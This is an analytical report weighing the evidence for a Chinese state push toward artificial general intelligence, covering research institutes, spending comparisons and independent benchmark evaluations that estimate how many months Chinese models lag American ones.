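Most of this evidence would look much the same at a university with no plan to build artificial general intelligence. The new AI institute studied machine vision and pattern recognition, which are standard subjects, and worked with large technology companies, as many computer scientists do. The university had written 93 papers with people at Tencent, 46 with Huawei, 24 with Baidu, 16 with CASIA and 11 with Alibaba, but the team acknowledged that these figures show only that the organizations collaborate. The figures don't distinguish research on general intelligence from work on narrower subjects such as face recognition.

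Three of the data points are more specific. Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term "AGI", was a visiting professor at a Xiamen laboratory. Jiang Min, a professor there, wrote papers with him and worked on AGI. The dean of humanities and some colleagues also supplied slides on the definition of AGI for a 2020 conference. These facts suggest that some people at the university cared about AGI, but a few interested professors could account for all three even if the university had no AGI program.

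Putting many weak signs together can make a case look much stronger than it is. Suppose each of the eight data points is 1.2 times as likely at a university with an AGI program as at one without. If they are independent, together they multiply the odds by

$$1.2^8 \approx 4.3$$

An analyst who began at even odds would then be 81 percent sure that the program exists. But the data points aren't independent, because any large AI institute will tend to have company partners, joint papers and professors with opinions about AGI. If all eight came from that one cause, they would be worth little more than a single data point, and the analyst should be only about 55 percent sure.

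### What the team missed in Wuhan

The team had the opposite problem in Wuhan, where it overlooked a real development until 2021. Looking back, Hannas and colleagues found several earlier signs. Liu Kai, a professor who taught in Wuhan, had organized Chinese AGI conferences since 2016, and an unusually large share of attendees came from institutes in the city. Two scientists there had won very large brain-mapping grants, which the team had treated as outliers. Three Wuhan organizations were also among the 20 that published the most AI papers in Chinese journals.

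These signs are less impressive than they seem in hindsight. According to the team, Liu left his Wuhan university in 2017. The paper counts show that Wuhan was already a big producer, but not that it was growing faster than its peers. Its three organizations published 34 percent more AI papers in 2020 than in 2015, while the top 20 together published 47 percent more.

The clearest sign came in May 2021, when CASIA, Huawei and Wuhan's East Lake High-tech Development Zone announced a "Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform". A simple alert for 通用人工智能 ("general artificial intelligence") would have caught it that day. That is a good argument for a monitoring system, though a fairly cheap one would have been enough.

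### BIGAI, BAAI and CASIA

Among China's institutions, BIGAI is the strongest evidence of an interest in AGI. Zhu Songchun left his post in Los Angeles and returned to China to found it after 28 years in the United States. The education ministry, the science ministry and the city of Beijing supported him. According to BIGAI's World Robot Conference brochure, he also heads Peking University's School of Intelligence and Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and holds a chair at Tsinghua. Both universities have run experimental undergraduate classes in general AI since 2021, and a joint doctoral program with leading universities followed in 2023. A student can therefore go from first-year courses to a research post within Zhu's network.

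By the time of a CSET study, the institute had recruited about 30 top scientists from leading American and British universities and planned to employ 1,000 researchers. Zhu told senior state bodies that his project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the program that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite. His comparison doesn't show whether officials agreed.

Johnson calls BIGAI a flagship of the state's pursuit of AGI. The city of Beijing may instead have wanted a famous scientist and let him choose the goal. It could also have had both motives, and the institute's founding is consistent with either one.

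In 2023 BIGAI and Peking University set up the National Key Laboratory of Cross-media General AI with the science ministry's approval. "Cross-media" refers to combining sight, hearing and language. The laboratory aims to build an agent with human abilities and values. The approval is good evidence that a national ministry accepts general AI as a research goal, but national key laboratory status isn't rare. Beijing has 21 such laboratories in AI, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (2025), and Beijing's statistics bureau counted 145 across all fields at the end of 2025.

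BIGAI also does a lot of ordinary applied work. It says its products are used in more than 20 industries. They monitor patients at a Beijing hospital, help teachers at more than 100 schools prepare lessons, and listen for leaks of molten metal at six aluminum companies. In its brochure, BIGAI also promotes several companies, including one that has raised more than 1 billion yuan and another that is designing an "AGI chip". Zhu may hope that this work will contribute to general AI, but an institute without that goal would have many of the same customers.

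BAAI is older and has closer ties to the companies that build large models. Beijing's science commission and Haidian District launched it in November 2018 to work on "the most fundamental and the most crucial problems", according to the Beijing Municipal Government. Its early aims included "strong artificial intelligence". According to *Huang Tiejun* (2025), from Peking University's Brain-inspired Lab, Huang says BAAI should do "what universities can't do and what enterprises are reluctant to do".

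In practice, companies were quite willing. Jiang (2024) reports in *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools* that several researchers who worked on Wudao, BAAI's early large model, now lead AI start-ups. Huang calls such companies a by-product, but they may be BAAI's largest contribution to general AI, since private investors can give them far more money than the academy could. A government running a crash program would probably have tried harder to keep the team together.

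A good deal of BAAI's more recent work is practical. It released four agents at its June 2026 conference, according to *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期* (郑, 2026). One helps doctors read heart scans, another helps scientists with research from literature review to writing the paper, and a third is a personal assistant. The research agent could in principle speed up AI research, though the article describes it as a tool for basic science.

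CASIA dates from 1956, so its existence is not evidence of work toward AGI. It is large and works on a very wide range of subjects, including a robot that places flexible electrodes in animals' brains. Hannas and colleagues put it on two of their three lists of ten organizations. Xu Bo's and Zeng Yi's groups are interested in general AI, but it would be a mistake to count the whole institute as an AGI program.

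In 2022 the team also predicted that others would copy BIGAI, first in Shanghai and then in the provinces. New institutes did open in the provinces, including one in Wuhan that November with Zhu as its chief scientist.

### Wuhan's platform and computing centers

CSET studied the city again three years later. In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) describe it as the test bed for a new approach to AGI, in which AI enters factories, offices and public services and becomes more intelligent by dealing with them. They expect the government to extend the system to the rest of the country if it seems to work.

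The 2021 platform is the older half of this project. Its founders said they wanted 自主可控通用人工智能, which Hannas and colleagues translate as "autonomously controllable AGI". In Chinese technology policy, 自主可控 is a stock phrase for products that China can make and manage without relying on foreigners. Huawei supplies the chips, and the developers call their system a "full-stack domestic" base for general AI. The phrase therefore probably means "general AI on Chinese technology", a much more ordinary ambition than the autonomous machine under human control that an English reader might picture. It also suits Huawei, which needs customers for its chips.

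CASIA set up an institute called Wuhan AI Research in December 2021 and planned a staff of 200. The institute works with CASIA and Huawei to develop Zidong Taichu, a model that handles text, images and sound. The model runs at the Wuhan AI Computing Center, which opened in May 2021 with a capacity of 100 petaflops, or 100,000 trillion calculations per second. The center's capacity had reached 400 petaflops by September 2024.

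Whether 400 petaflops is a lot depends on the job. The time needed to train a model is

$$t = \frac{C}{P \times u}$$

where $C$ is the number of calculations, $P$ is the center's peak speed and $u$ is the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ calculations. If the 400 petaflops refer to the kind of arithmetic developers use for training, and $u$ is 0.4, the center could do this in about three weeks. Outside estimates for GPT-4, from 2023, are around $2 \times 10^{25}$, which would take the center four years.

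Wuhan also has a supercomputing center next door that serves fields such as aerospace, genetics and defense, and China Mobile claims 1,500 petaflops for its own center in the city. Hannas and colleagues cite a projection of 30,000 petaflops for Wuhan in 2025. A developer with all of that in a single working cluster could repeat GPT-4's training in about 19 days, but the capacity belongs to several operators with many customers. The AI Computing Center alone was serving 300 companies in September 2024, and its users include geneticists and a project that interprets satellite images. This pattern fits a city trying to attract industry, and it is nearly the opposite of what Chan would expect from a government racing to AGI.

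Hannas and colleagues argue that serving the companies also helps the AI to develop. For that to happen, data from the companies' work would have to return to the developers and improve the model at other tasks. A model trained to detect faulty machines by sound in one factory may get better only at detecting faulty machines. Their report shows that there are many customers but gives no example of such broader improvement.

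Outside analysts also quote Wuhan AI Research's motto, "based in Wuhan, radiating to Hubei, and serving the whole country", as a statement of China's intent to roll out AGI from the city. The motto is weak evidence of that intent, because Chinese institutes often use versions of this formula, and even a provincial hospital might use it.

### The social simulator

The newer half of the project is a "large-scale social simulator" (大型社会模拟器). Peking University's Wuhan institute is building it under Zhu and Wu Zhiqiang, an engineer who used to teach at Wright State University in Ohio.

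Its builders say the simulator contains a realistic three-dimensional world full of artificial agents, each with values that guide its decisions. The agents respond to one another, and their behavior produces larger patterns, as individual drivers' choices produce traffic jams. Officials could test a policy change in the simulation before trying it on real people. Zhu said in October 2024 that version 1.0 combined data on individuals, groups and public services. He expected it to help manage very large cities, for example by monitoring the movement of people. In March 2025 Chen Shuo of BIGAI said the simulator could model a society of millions.

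BIGAI's brochure describes even larger plans, with simulations at four scales, from companies of up to 1,000 agents to civilizations of up to 10 billion, more than the world's population.

Hannas and colleagues think the simulator is meant to optimize human behavior and learn from it, and so help AGI emerge. Their view combines four claims, each with weaker evidence than the one before: the simulator runs, it behaves like the real city, officials use it, and it becomes more intelligent through use.

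Some version of the social simulator may well be running. Wu said in June 2024 that the basic platform was complete, and epidemiologists have simulated populations of millions for about 20 years, though with much simpler agents. In February 2025, 16 researchers at Tsinghua published a paper on an AI "testbed for computational social experiments", covering questions such as how inflammatory messages spread. Hannas and colleagues treat this as further development of the social simulator. The paper supports the general idea, but doesn't show that the system in Wuhan works.

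The CSET report relies on the builders for the claim that the simulator behaves like the real city. They say that it "accurately" deduces how society works. Zhu's remarks about managing cities mostly describe what the simulator will do. None of the report's evidence shows the system becoming more intelligent through use.

An outside test of accuracy would be fairly simple. The builders could predict something measurable, such as how many people will use each subway station after a line closes, and publish the prediction beforehand. Someone else could then compare the error with that of a simple method, such as assuming that passengers will go to the nearest open station:

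$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{simulator}}}{E_{\text{simple}}}$$

If the simple method is wrong by 10 percent on average and the simulator by 8 percent, the simulator's skill score is 0.2. A score of zero or less would mean that the simulator, with its millions of agents, was no more accurate than the simple method. The builders would need a rising score to show that the system learns, and improvement on questions unlike those it had practiced to show progress toward general AI.

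Recognition from abroad does not replace such a test. BIGAI lists an American think tank's July 2025 report on the simulator among its milestones. If the think tank relied on the builders' descriptions, as CSET largely did, its report does not independently confirm that the simulator works as described.

Hannas and colleagues also say that a January 2025 guide from the National Natural Science Foundation confirmed state backing for the simulator. The passage they quote invites research on realistic multi-agent simulations but doesn't mention Wuhan, Peking University or Zhu's system, so it shows only that the state funds this kind of research. BIGAI's description of the project as a national experimental base for "intelligent social governance" is better evidence of official support for the simulator, though it comes from the institute itself.

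Strong official support for a system wouldn't show what the state wants from it. A government that cared only about crowds, traffic and protests would also have good reason to fund a system that promised early warnings.

### Grants and budgets

The foundation's grants give some idea of how much the state was paying for the more speculative research. Hannas and colleagues compiled these figures in 2020 from incomplete data:

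| Subject | Grants in 2018 | Amount | Grants in 2019 | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-inspired AI | 31 | $2.5 million | 19 | $2.0 million |
| Maps of the brain's connections | 18 | $4.0 million | 11 | $1.4 million |
| Brain-computer interfaces | 20 | $1.7 million | 19 | $2.2 million |
| Total | 69 | $8.1 million | 49 | $5.6 million |

The average grant was under $120,000. Only about a third of the money went to brain-inspired AI, and the other two subjects have obvious medical uses. The totals leave out the two Wuhan awards, $10.2 million for a system to map whole brains and $2.8 million for imaging their connections. Counting those awards as spending on general AI would nearly double the total for the other 118 grants, so the result depends heavily on whether a better brain map is a step toward AGI.

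The grants, which total $8.1 million, are small in any case. In an early estimate, made with low to moderate confidence, CSET put the Chinese government's 2018 spending on AI research and development at a few billion dollars and thought it probably favored applied work. Even if the true figure was only $1 billion, the grants would be less than 1 percent of it. Local governments often add to these grants, but they would have to add a great deal to make them a large share of government AI spending.

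BAAI's early spending was of a similar size. It planned to support 100 scientists a year until 2021 with more than 500,000 yuan each, according to Xinhua's *Beijing to support 100 AI talents each year* (2019). That comes to at least 50 million yuan a year, or about $7.5 million, for this program alone.

Neither BIGAI's brochure nor the city's budget summary gives the institute's cost. The summary, the Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission's *2026年度部门预算信息公开* (2026), lists total planned spending of 10.34 billion yuan, up 8.9 percent from the year before. The commission says part of the increase is for "new-type" research institutes, the category that includes BIGAI, but gives no separate figure for BIGAI or BAAI. The commission's budget covers every field of science the city supports, including medicine and new materials.

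BIGAI would spend roughly 1 billion yuan a year if it employed all 1,000 of the researchers it once planned for and each cost 1 million yuan a year, including equipment. The cost per person is a guess, set at about twice what BAAI gave its scholars, and it could be too low if BIGAI buys a lot of computing power.

Beijing has much more money for the AI industry. Dou reports in *Beijing to Invest up to USD13.7 Billion in AI and Robotics Startups* that the city has launched a fund of up to 100 billion yuan, which can run for as long as 15 years. The final amount could be far less, and the city hopes that much of the investment will come from private sources. Colvin, Liu and colleagues warn in *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* that estimates of announced Chinese spending are uncertain and may not be comparable with American figures.

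Companies spend even more. A research team at Renmin University expected China's largest technology companies and telecom operators to invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025). Alibaba alone planned to spend more than 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI hardware over three years.

| Spending | Billion yuan a year |
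|---|---|
| Foundation grants for AI-brain research, 2018 | about 0.05 |
| BAAI's program for scientists, 2019 | at least 0.05 |
| BIGAI, on the guess above | 1 |
| Zhipu's research and development, at its rate in early 2026 | 4.3 |
| Beijing's AI and robotics fund, if it spends the maximum evenly over 15 years | 6.7 |
| Beijing's science commission, all fields, 2026 | 10.3 |
| Alibaba's cloud and AI hardware, 2025 to 2027 | almost 130 |
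| Largest technology and telephone companies, AI investment, 2025 | 490 |

These figures measure different things, and much of the companies' spending goes to data centers that serve ordinary customers, but the differences are so large that these problems hardly affect the comparison. Zhipu's research spending is more than four times the amount guessed for BIGAI, even though Zhipu is a fairly young company.

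Investors put more than 95 billion yuan into Beijing's AI companies in the first half of 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). That is about nine times what the city's science commission planned to spend on all science for the whole year.

The $47 billion chip fund is about 30 times the commission's annual budget, and the central government set aside 1.24 trillion yuan for science and technology in 2025. The state could easily afford to give Zhu's project large sums if the leadership considered it as important as nuclear weapons once were.

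### How large an effort this is

American export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese developers can buy, however much money they have, and so how quickly they can train very large models. The shortage is poor evidence of China's intentions, because the country would face it whether or not it was pursuing AGI.

The Manhattan Project, a national crash program, cost about 0.4 percent of American GDP at its peak. The same share of China's GDP, which is about 140 trillion yuan a year, would be 560 billion yuan. If BIGAI, BAAI and the general AI groups at CASIA each spent 1 billion yuan a year, which is probably a generous estimate, their combined spending would be about half of 1 percent of that amount.

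The only AI spending in China on the scale of the Manhattan Project is the 490 billion yuan from large companies. Some of it pays for models whose developers hope to reach AGI, but the companies also expect to earn it back from customers, and they are competing with one another.

The public evidence therefore fits a real, lasting research effort with state support, in which perhaps a few thousand people work on alternatives to large models. That is more than many countries could manage, but small enough for Beijing to support as a long shot without expecting it to succeed soon.

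Zhu argues that general AI needs little data and few chips. If he is right, even a low budget of a billion yuan a year might be enough. Secret military spending could add to the total, and CSET found defense research especially hard to estimate. But a secret program to build very large models would need many advanced chips, and Chinese companies that are already short of them would probably notice if so many were diverted.

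## How the announced systems perform when tested

The best way to check Zhu's belief that general AI needs little data and few chips is to look at what his institute has built. Developers who spend heavily on large models should be judged the same way. Chinese laboratories have announced many milestones since 2021, and some sounded much more impressive than anything outsiders could confirm.

### The parameter race of 2021

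In June 2021 BAAI announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3 and slightly more than Google's largest experimental model. BAAI said Wu Dao matched or beat the best published results on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and showed it writing poems and drawing pictures. Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's chairman, said the way to AGI was "big models and big computer". BAAI's researchers released some of the project's smaller models, but outsiders never had a good opportunity to test the largest one.

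Alibaba went further that autumn with a 10-trillion-parameter version of its M6 model, which it trained in ten days on 512 chips. To manage this, its engineers made the network's layers share one set of parameters at first and gave each layer its own copy only later. The model therefore spent part of its training with far fewer than 10 trillion separate parameters. Alibaba described this clever method openly in a paper.

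The model also got very little training for its size. If each chip did 40 trillion useful calculations a second, which was realistic at the time, ten days came to

$$512 \times 864{,}000 \times (4 \times 10^{13}) \approx 1.8 \times 10^{22}$$

calculations. GPT-3 took about $3 \times 10^{23}$. Alibaba's model therefore had 57 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and about 6 percent as much training.

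A parameter usually starts as a random number and becomes useful only when training adjusts it. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that a language model's error in predicting text, $L$, roughly follows

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. Adding parameters shrinks only the middle term. If a model has seen too little text, the last term stays large however big the model is. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed its older Gopher, with 280 billion, because Chinchilla had trained on more than four times as much text.

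Parameter counts are still a poor guide to performance. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, gives Zhipu's GLM-5.2 a score of 51 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44, although DeepSeek's model has more than twice as many parameters. Moonshot kept its Kimi models at a trillion parameters from K2 to K2.6, but their score on a capability index from the research group Epoch AI rose from 145.6 in November 2025 to 151.6 in April 2026. Chen and Gu nevertheless began their *Global Times* account of China's AI strength with the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3, "the world's largest open-source model" by that measure.

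CASIA's Zidong Taichu, also from 2021, was much smaller, at 100 billion parameters. CASIA emphasized its range, calling it the first large model to combine text, images and sound. Version 2.0 added video, sensor signals and three-dimensional scenes in 2023, and CASIA demonstrated it interpreting music and navigating a virtual room. A model can accept all these kinds of input and still reason badly about each. NIST, the American standards agency, lists assessments of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, but none of Zidong Taichu.

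### Tong Tong and SpikingBrain

BIGAI introduced its virtual girl Tong Tong in Beijing in January 2024 and compared her to a child of three or four. In the demonstrations she straightened a crooked picture, fetched a stool if it was too high to reach, and found a towel to wipe up spilled milk. BIGAI said that she did these things because of her own values and that nobody had told her to. A second version, which BIGAI compared to a child of five or six, followed in 2025.

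Tong Tong is China's clearest attempt to show an agent that finds its own tasks, but BIGAI built the agent, the room and the objects, and chose what to show. As with the cup in the Tong Test, the behavior alone doesn't show whether it came from her values or from a rule her developers wrote. BIGAI already publishes scores for foreign language models on its own household tasks, so it could let someone else choose new tasks and publish Tong Tong's score beside those of the foreign models. Comparing her to a three-year-old also invites people to assume she has a child's other abilities, such as recognizing a joke, which nobody has tested.

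CASIA's brain-inspired model, SpikingBrain, is easier to check because the institute released the weights of its smaller, 7-billion-parameter version in September 2025. CASIA said this version performed about as well as comparable open models after training on roughly 150 billion tokens, less than 2 percent of the usual amount. It also said the model could begin answering a 4-million-token prompt more than 100 times as fast as an ordinary model, and that it ran on Chinese chips from MetaX.

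CASIA built SpikingBrain by converting Alibaba's Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model already trained on 18 trillion tokens. CASIA used the 150 billion tokens for this conversion. SpikingBrain is therefore good evidence that developers can change a language model's design without losing most of its ability, but not that a brain-inspired model can learn language from little data.

The speed is more impressive, though it comes mainly from a change in how the model handles long texts and only partly from the spikes. An ordinary model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a prompt four times as long needs about 16 times as many comparisons. SpikingBrain's method needs only about four times as much work. CASIA measured an advantage of 26.5 times at 1 million tokens and estimated the advantage at 4 million. The estimate is reasonable, since

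$$26.5 \times \frac{16}{4} = 106$$

The spikes should save energy, because about 69 percent of the signals in the network are zero and suitable hardware could skip them. But CASIA ran the model on ordinary graphics chips, so those savings are still mostly a prediction. SpikingBrain is promising efficiency research, but so far it only does faster what the conventional model it was based on could already do.

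### Humanoid robots outside demonstrations

A robot's weaknesses are harder to hide, because a factory manager can count how many boxes it moves. In a report for MERICS in April 2026, Chang and colleagues found that the humanoids in videos of dancing and kickboxing seldom act on their own. Their makers either program the movements beforehand or have someone operate the robot remotely. Kickboxing shows that a robot has good motors and balance, which are real achievements, but it doesn't show that the robot can decide what to do.

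Most humanoids in factories do limited jobs in small trials at a single site. Kepler's K2 carries loads of up to 30 kilograms. UBTech is testing its Walker robots on quality inspection, sorting and simple assembly in electric car plants. The robots struggle to fit cables or insert small parts. UBTech's founder, who has no reason to underestimate the robots he sells, says that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans".

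Chang and colleagues cite a Guotai Securities calculation that a humanoid becomes worth buying at 160,000 yuan, which is two years of a worker's cost at 80,000 yuan a year. The economics look worse if the robot does only half a worker's job, because the price would then have to be 80,000 yuan unless the robot works two shifts. Chinese humanoids cost an average of 300,000 to 500,000 yuan. China made 12,800 of them in 2025, about 90 percent of the world's total, mainly for training centers, laboratories, logistics and manufacturing. It made 556,000 conventional industrial robots in the same year.

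The robots' software is also narrower than the word "general" suggests. The most ambitious design is a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction and produces movements directly. Galbot uses one such model to grasp things, another to navigate and a third to work in shops. A robot that needs a separate model for shop work is much less adaptable than the machine Hannas and colleagues describe, which moves along the assembly line and learns to build a different car. China's lead in hardware may help it collect the data needed to close this gap, but Google DeepMind originated the vision-language-action approach, and most of the main Chinese companies depend on Nvidia's tools.

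### How outsiders test the large models

Outsiders know far more about China's large models, mainly because Chinese developers let anyone download them. In September 2025 CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American models in performance, cost and security. Two months later CAISI called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release.

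The most detailed test came in spring 2026. CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. It then estimated an overall ability for each model with a method that psychologists use for exams. The chance that model $i$ solves task $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $\delta_j$ is the task's difficulty. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. This is better than averaging the scores, because a model gets more credit for solving tasks that most others fail.

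| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level science questions (GPQA) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| School mathematics competition (PUMaC) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Fixing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
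| Overall ability | 800 | 999 | 1260 |

On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scores 460 points higher than DeepSeek's model, so its odds are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

Nearly all of this gap comes from the last three tests. On the science and mathematics questions, the models score too close to full marks for much difference to show. PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are also not public, so developers can't easily train for them. DeepSeek reported that its model matched American models about two months old on tests that DeepSeek chose, while CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

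There is some evidence against bias in CAISI's evaluation, although an American government agency might want to find that China is behind. CAISI says it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. It ran the model on its own computers and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores. It also reported that V4 was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, a better cost result for DeepSeek than in 2025.

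Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did somewhat better. The company rated its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, then six months old, and called it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent on the public software test and 42 percent on PortBench, where Opus 4.8 scored 61 percent and GPT-5.5 78 percent. It did no better on PortBench than DeepSeek V4, so its gains on other tests may partly come from training on similar tasks.

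Tests by the British government's institute, AISI, support the general picture. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 matched American models from four months earlier on short hacking tasks, and from nearly seven months earlier on a long attack against a simulated company. The gap in 2025 was six to ten months. AISI tested only hacking and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

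METR, an American research group, measures how long a task a model can complete. It pays skilled people to do software tasks, records how long they take, and then fits a curve to the model's successes:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, so METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is the time the task takes a person. In June 2025 METR gave DeepSeek's R1-0528 eight attempts at each of 131 tasks and estimated a horizon of 31 minutes. A version of Claude from October 2024 had reached 29 minutes and OpenAI's o1 had reached 39 in December 2024, so DeepSeek was about six or seven months behind. OpenAI's o3, released a few weeks before R1-0528, had a horizon of 92 minutes.

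DeepSeek's model looked weaker still when METR required success 80 percent of the time. Its horizon fell to under 4 minutes, compared with 20 for o3. These estimates are rough. The 31-minute estimate could be anywhere from 13 to 64 minutes, and METR spent only about a day learning how to get the best from each model. METR has tested few Chinese models since. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so this test may soon be unable to distinguish between the best models.

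### How a score becomes a lag in months

Saying that China is seven months behind means that its best model matches an American one from seven months ago. For each day, Epoch AI takes the highest Chinese score on its capability index, which combines many benchmarks. It then finds the last day on which the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag between the two days averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and ranged from four to 14 months.

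Other reasonable rules give a different lag, even with the same scores. Zhipu released GLM-5.1 on April 7, 2026, and Epoch AI scores it at 149.9. OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached 150.0 exactly eight months earlier. No American model clearly improved on GPT-5 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, with a score of 153.5. The lag is eight months if an analyst counts from the day an American company first reached GLM-5.1's level. Under Epoch's rule it is less than five months, because the best American model was still no better than GLM-5.1 in mid-November.

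An analyst could also convert the difference in scores into time. The best American model when GLM-5.1 came out scored 157.7, which is 7.8 points higher. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, so the lag is

$$\frac{7.8}{14} \times 12 \approx 6.7 \text{ months}$$

None of these answers is wrong. They differ because companies release models in jumps, and each rule treats the quiet periods between jumps differently.

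All three rules look backward, which can make a follower seem closer than it is. If American companies make a sudden large advance, a Chinese model that matches their previous level will seem only a few months behind, even if it needs another year to match the advance. AISI gives a similar warning about GLM-5.2, which it compared with American models from before the large jump in hacking ability in April 2026.

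Public tests compare models by release date, but a company may use a model internally before releasing it. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). If Chinese companies release their models more quickly, the gap between the laboratories is larger than the gap between their released models.

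Percentages can mislead even more. Caixin Global, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports a gap of 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models. Earlier editions of the index compared ratings from Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. If the new figure also compares Arena ratings, and those ratings are near 1,500, then 2.7 percent is about 40 points, and people would prefer the American answer about 56 percent of the time. That would be a small difference in what ordinary users like, and almost no evidence of which model can rewrite a large program.

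### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. The next day, the news site Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead*, partly because K3 had finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking at 40 percent lower cost. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

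Good evidence supported the claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world, with a score of 57, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On a private test of long office tasks, only Fable 5 did better. K3 also led a ranking of web page design, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

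Artificial Analysis reports that K3's hallucination rate on factual questions was 51 percent, up from 39 percent for K2.6. K3 also answered 46 percent of the questions correctly, up from 33 percent. If the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among questions a model didn't get right, K3 answered about 28 percent of all questions wrongly, compared with 26 percent for K2.6. The increase would then be less serious than it sounds, because K3 mostly gave correct answers where K2.6 had declined to answer.

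K3 did much worse on the hardest tasks. The Decoder reports that it solved about 39 percent of the most difficult problems in Epoch AI's mathematics test, where some American models solve close to 90 percent. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a similar gap in hacking. The strongest American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 17 for K3 and 11 for GLM-5.2. When the testers asked K3 to exploit 41 flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, it never gained full control, while the best models did so in 20 cases on average. The testers had turned off some of the American models' safeguards, so these results measure the models' capabilities rather than what ordinary customers can do with them.

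The mixed results explain why estimates of K3's lag differ. scaling01, an independent commentator, calculated a lag of about a month and a half from the Artificial Analysis index, and about five months from an unofficial estimate of K3's score on Epoch AI's index. Office tasks and short programming jobs make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, by scaling01's count, whereas Epoch AI's gives more weight to tasks that few models can solve. The Artificial Analysis index is more useful to a company choosing an assistant for its accounts department, but Epoch AI's is probably better for judging how close China is to general AI, because that depends on the abilities that models still lack.

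| Chinese model | Tester or source of the calculation | Estimated lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528, May 2025 | METR | 6 to 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | 8 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | 6 |
| GLM-5.2, hacking only | AISI | 4 to 7 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026, everyday tasks | scaling01 | 1.5 |
| Kimi K3, wider range of tasks | scaling01 | 5 |

The LessWrong post *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* adds that K3's unofficial Epoch score is exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, which had been improving quickly for years. That is a strong argument against the idea that China suddenly erased America's lead in July.

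Zhipu followed in August with GLM-5.3, which scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to SemiAnalysis (2026). American companies have also released stronger models since K3 came out, so these lags may not hold at the end of 2026. Scores from different months can also be hard to compare. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 52 points in April, but the company gave the same model 44 in July, almost certainly because it had made the index harder.

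### An AI scientist that can't reliably discover

Zhejiang University's Qiushi Engine is a more direct test of whether Chinese systems can do research. Its developers launched it in July 2026 as an agent capable of "end-to-end autonomous scientific discovery", including work in physical laboratories. According to *Chinese AI agent outperforms Anthropic's Claude Code in autonomous research* (Bela, 2026), it led the ResearchClawBench ranking within about a week of its launch, and Claude Code was third.

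A team led by the Shanghai AI Laboratory designed the ranking. Each agent carries out a piece of research independently, and the testers compare its results with a paper that human scientists wrote on the same subject. This comparison is a sensible way to test research skills, but it relies on questions already known to be worth asking and to have answers, which a scientist making a discovery doesn't know in advance. Qiushi Engine's first place is therefore consistent with Bela's report that it can't yet reliably make new discoveries.

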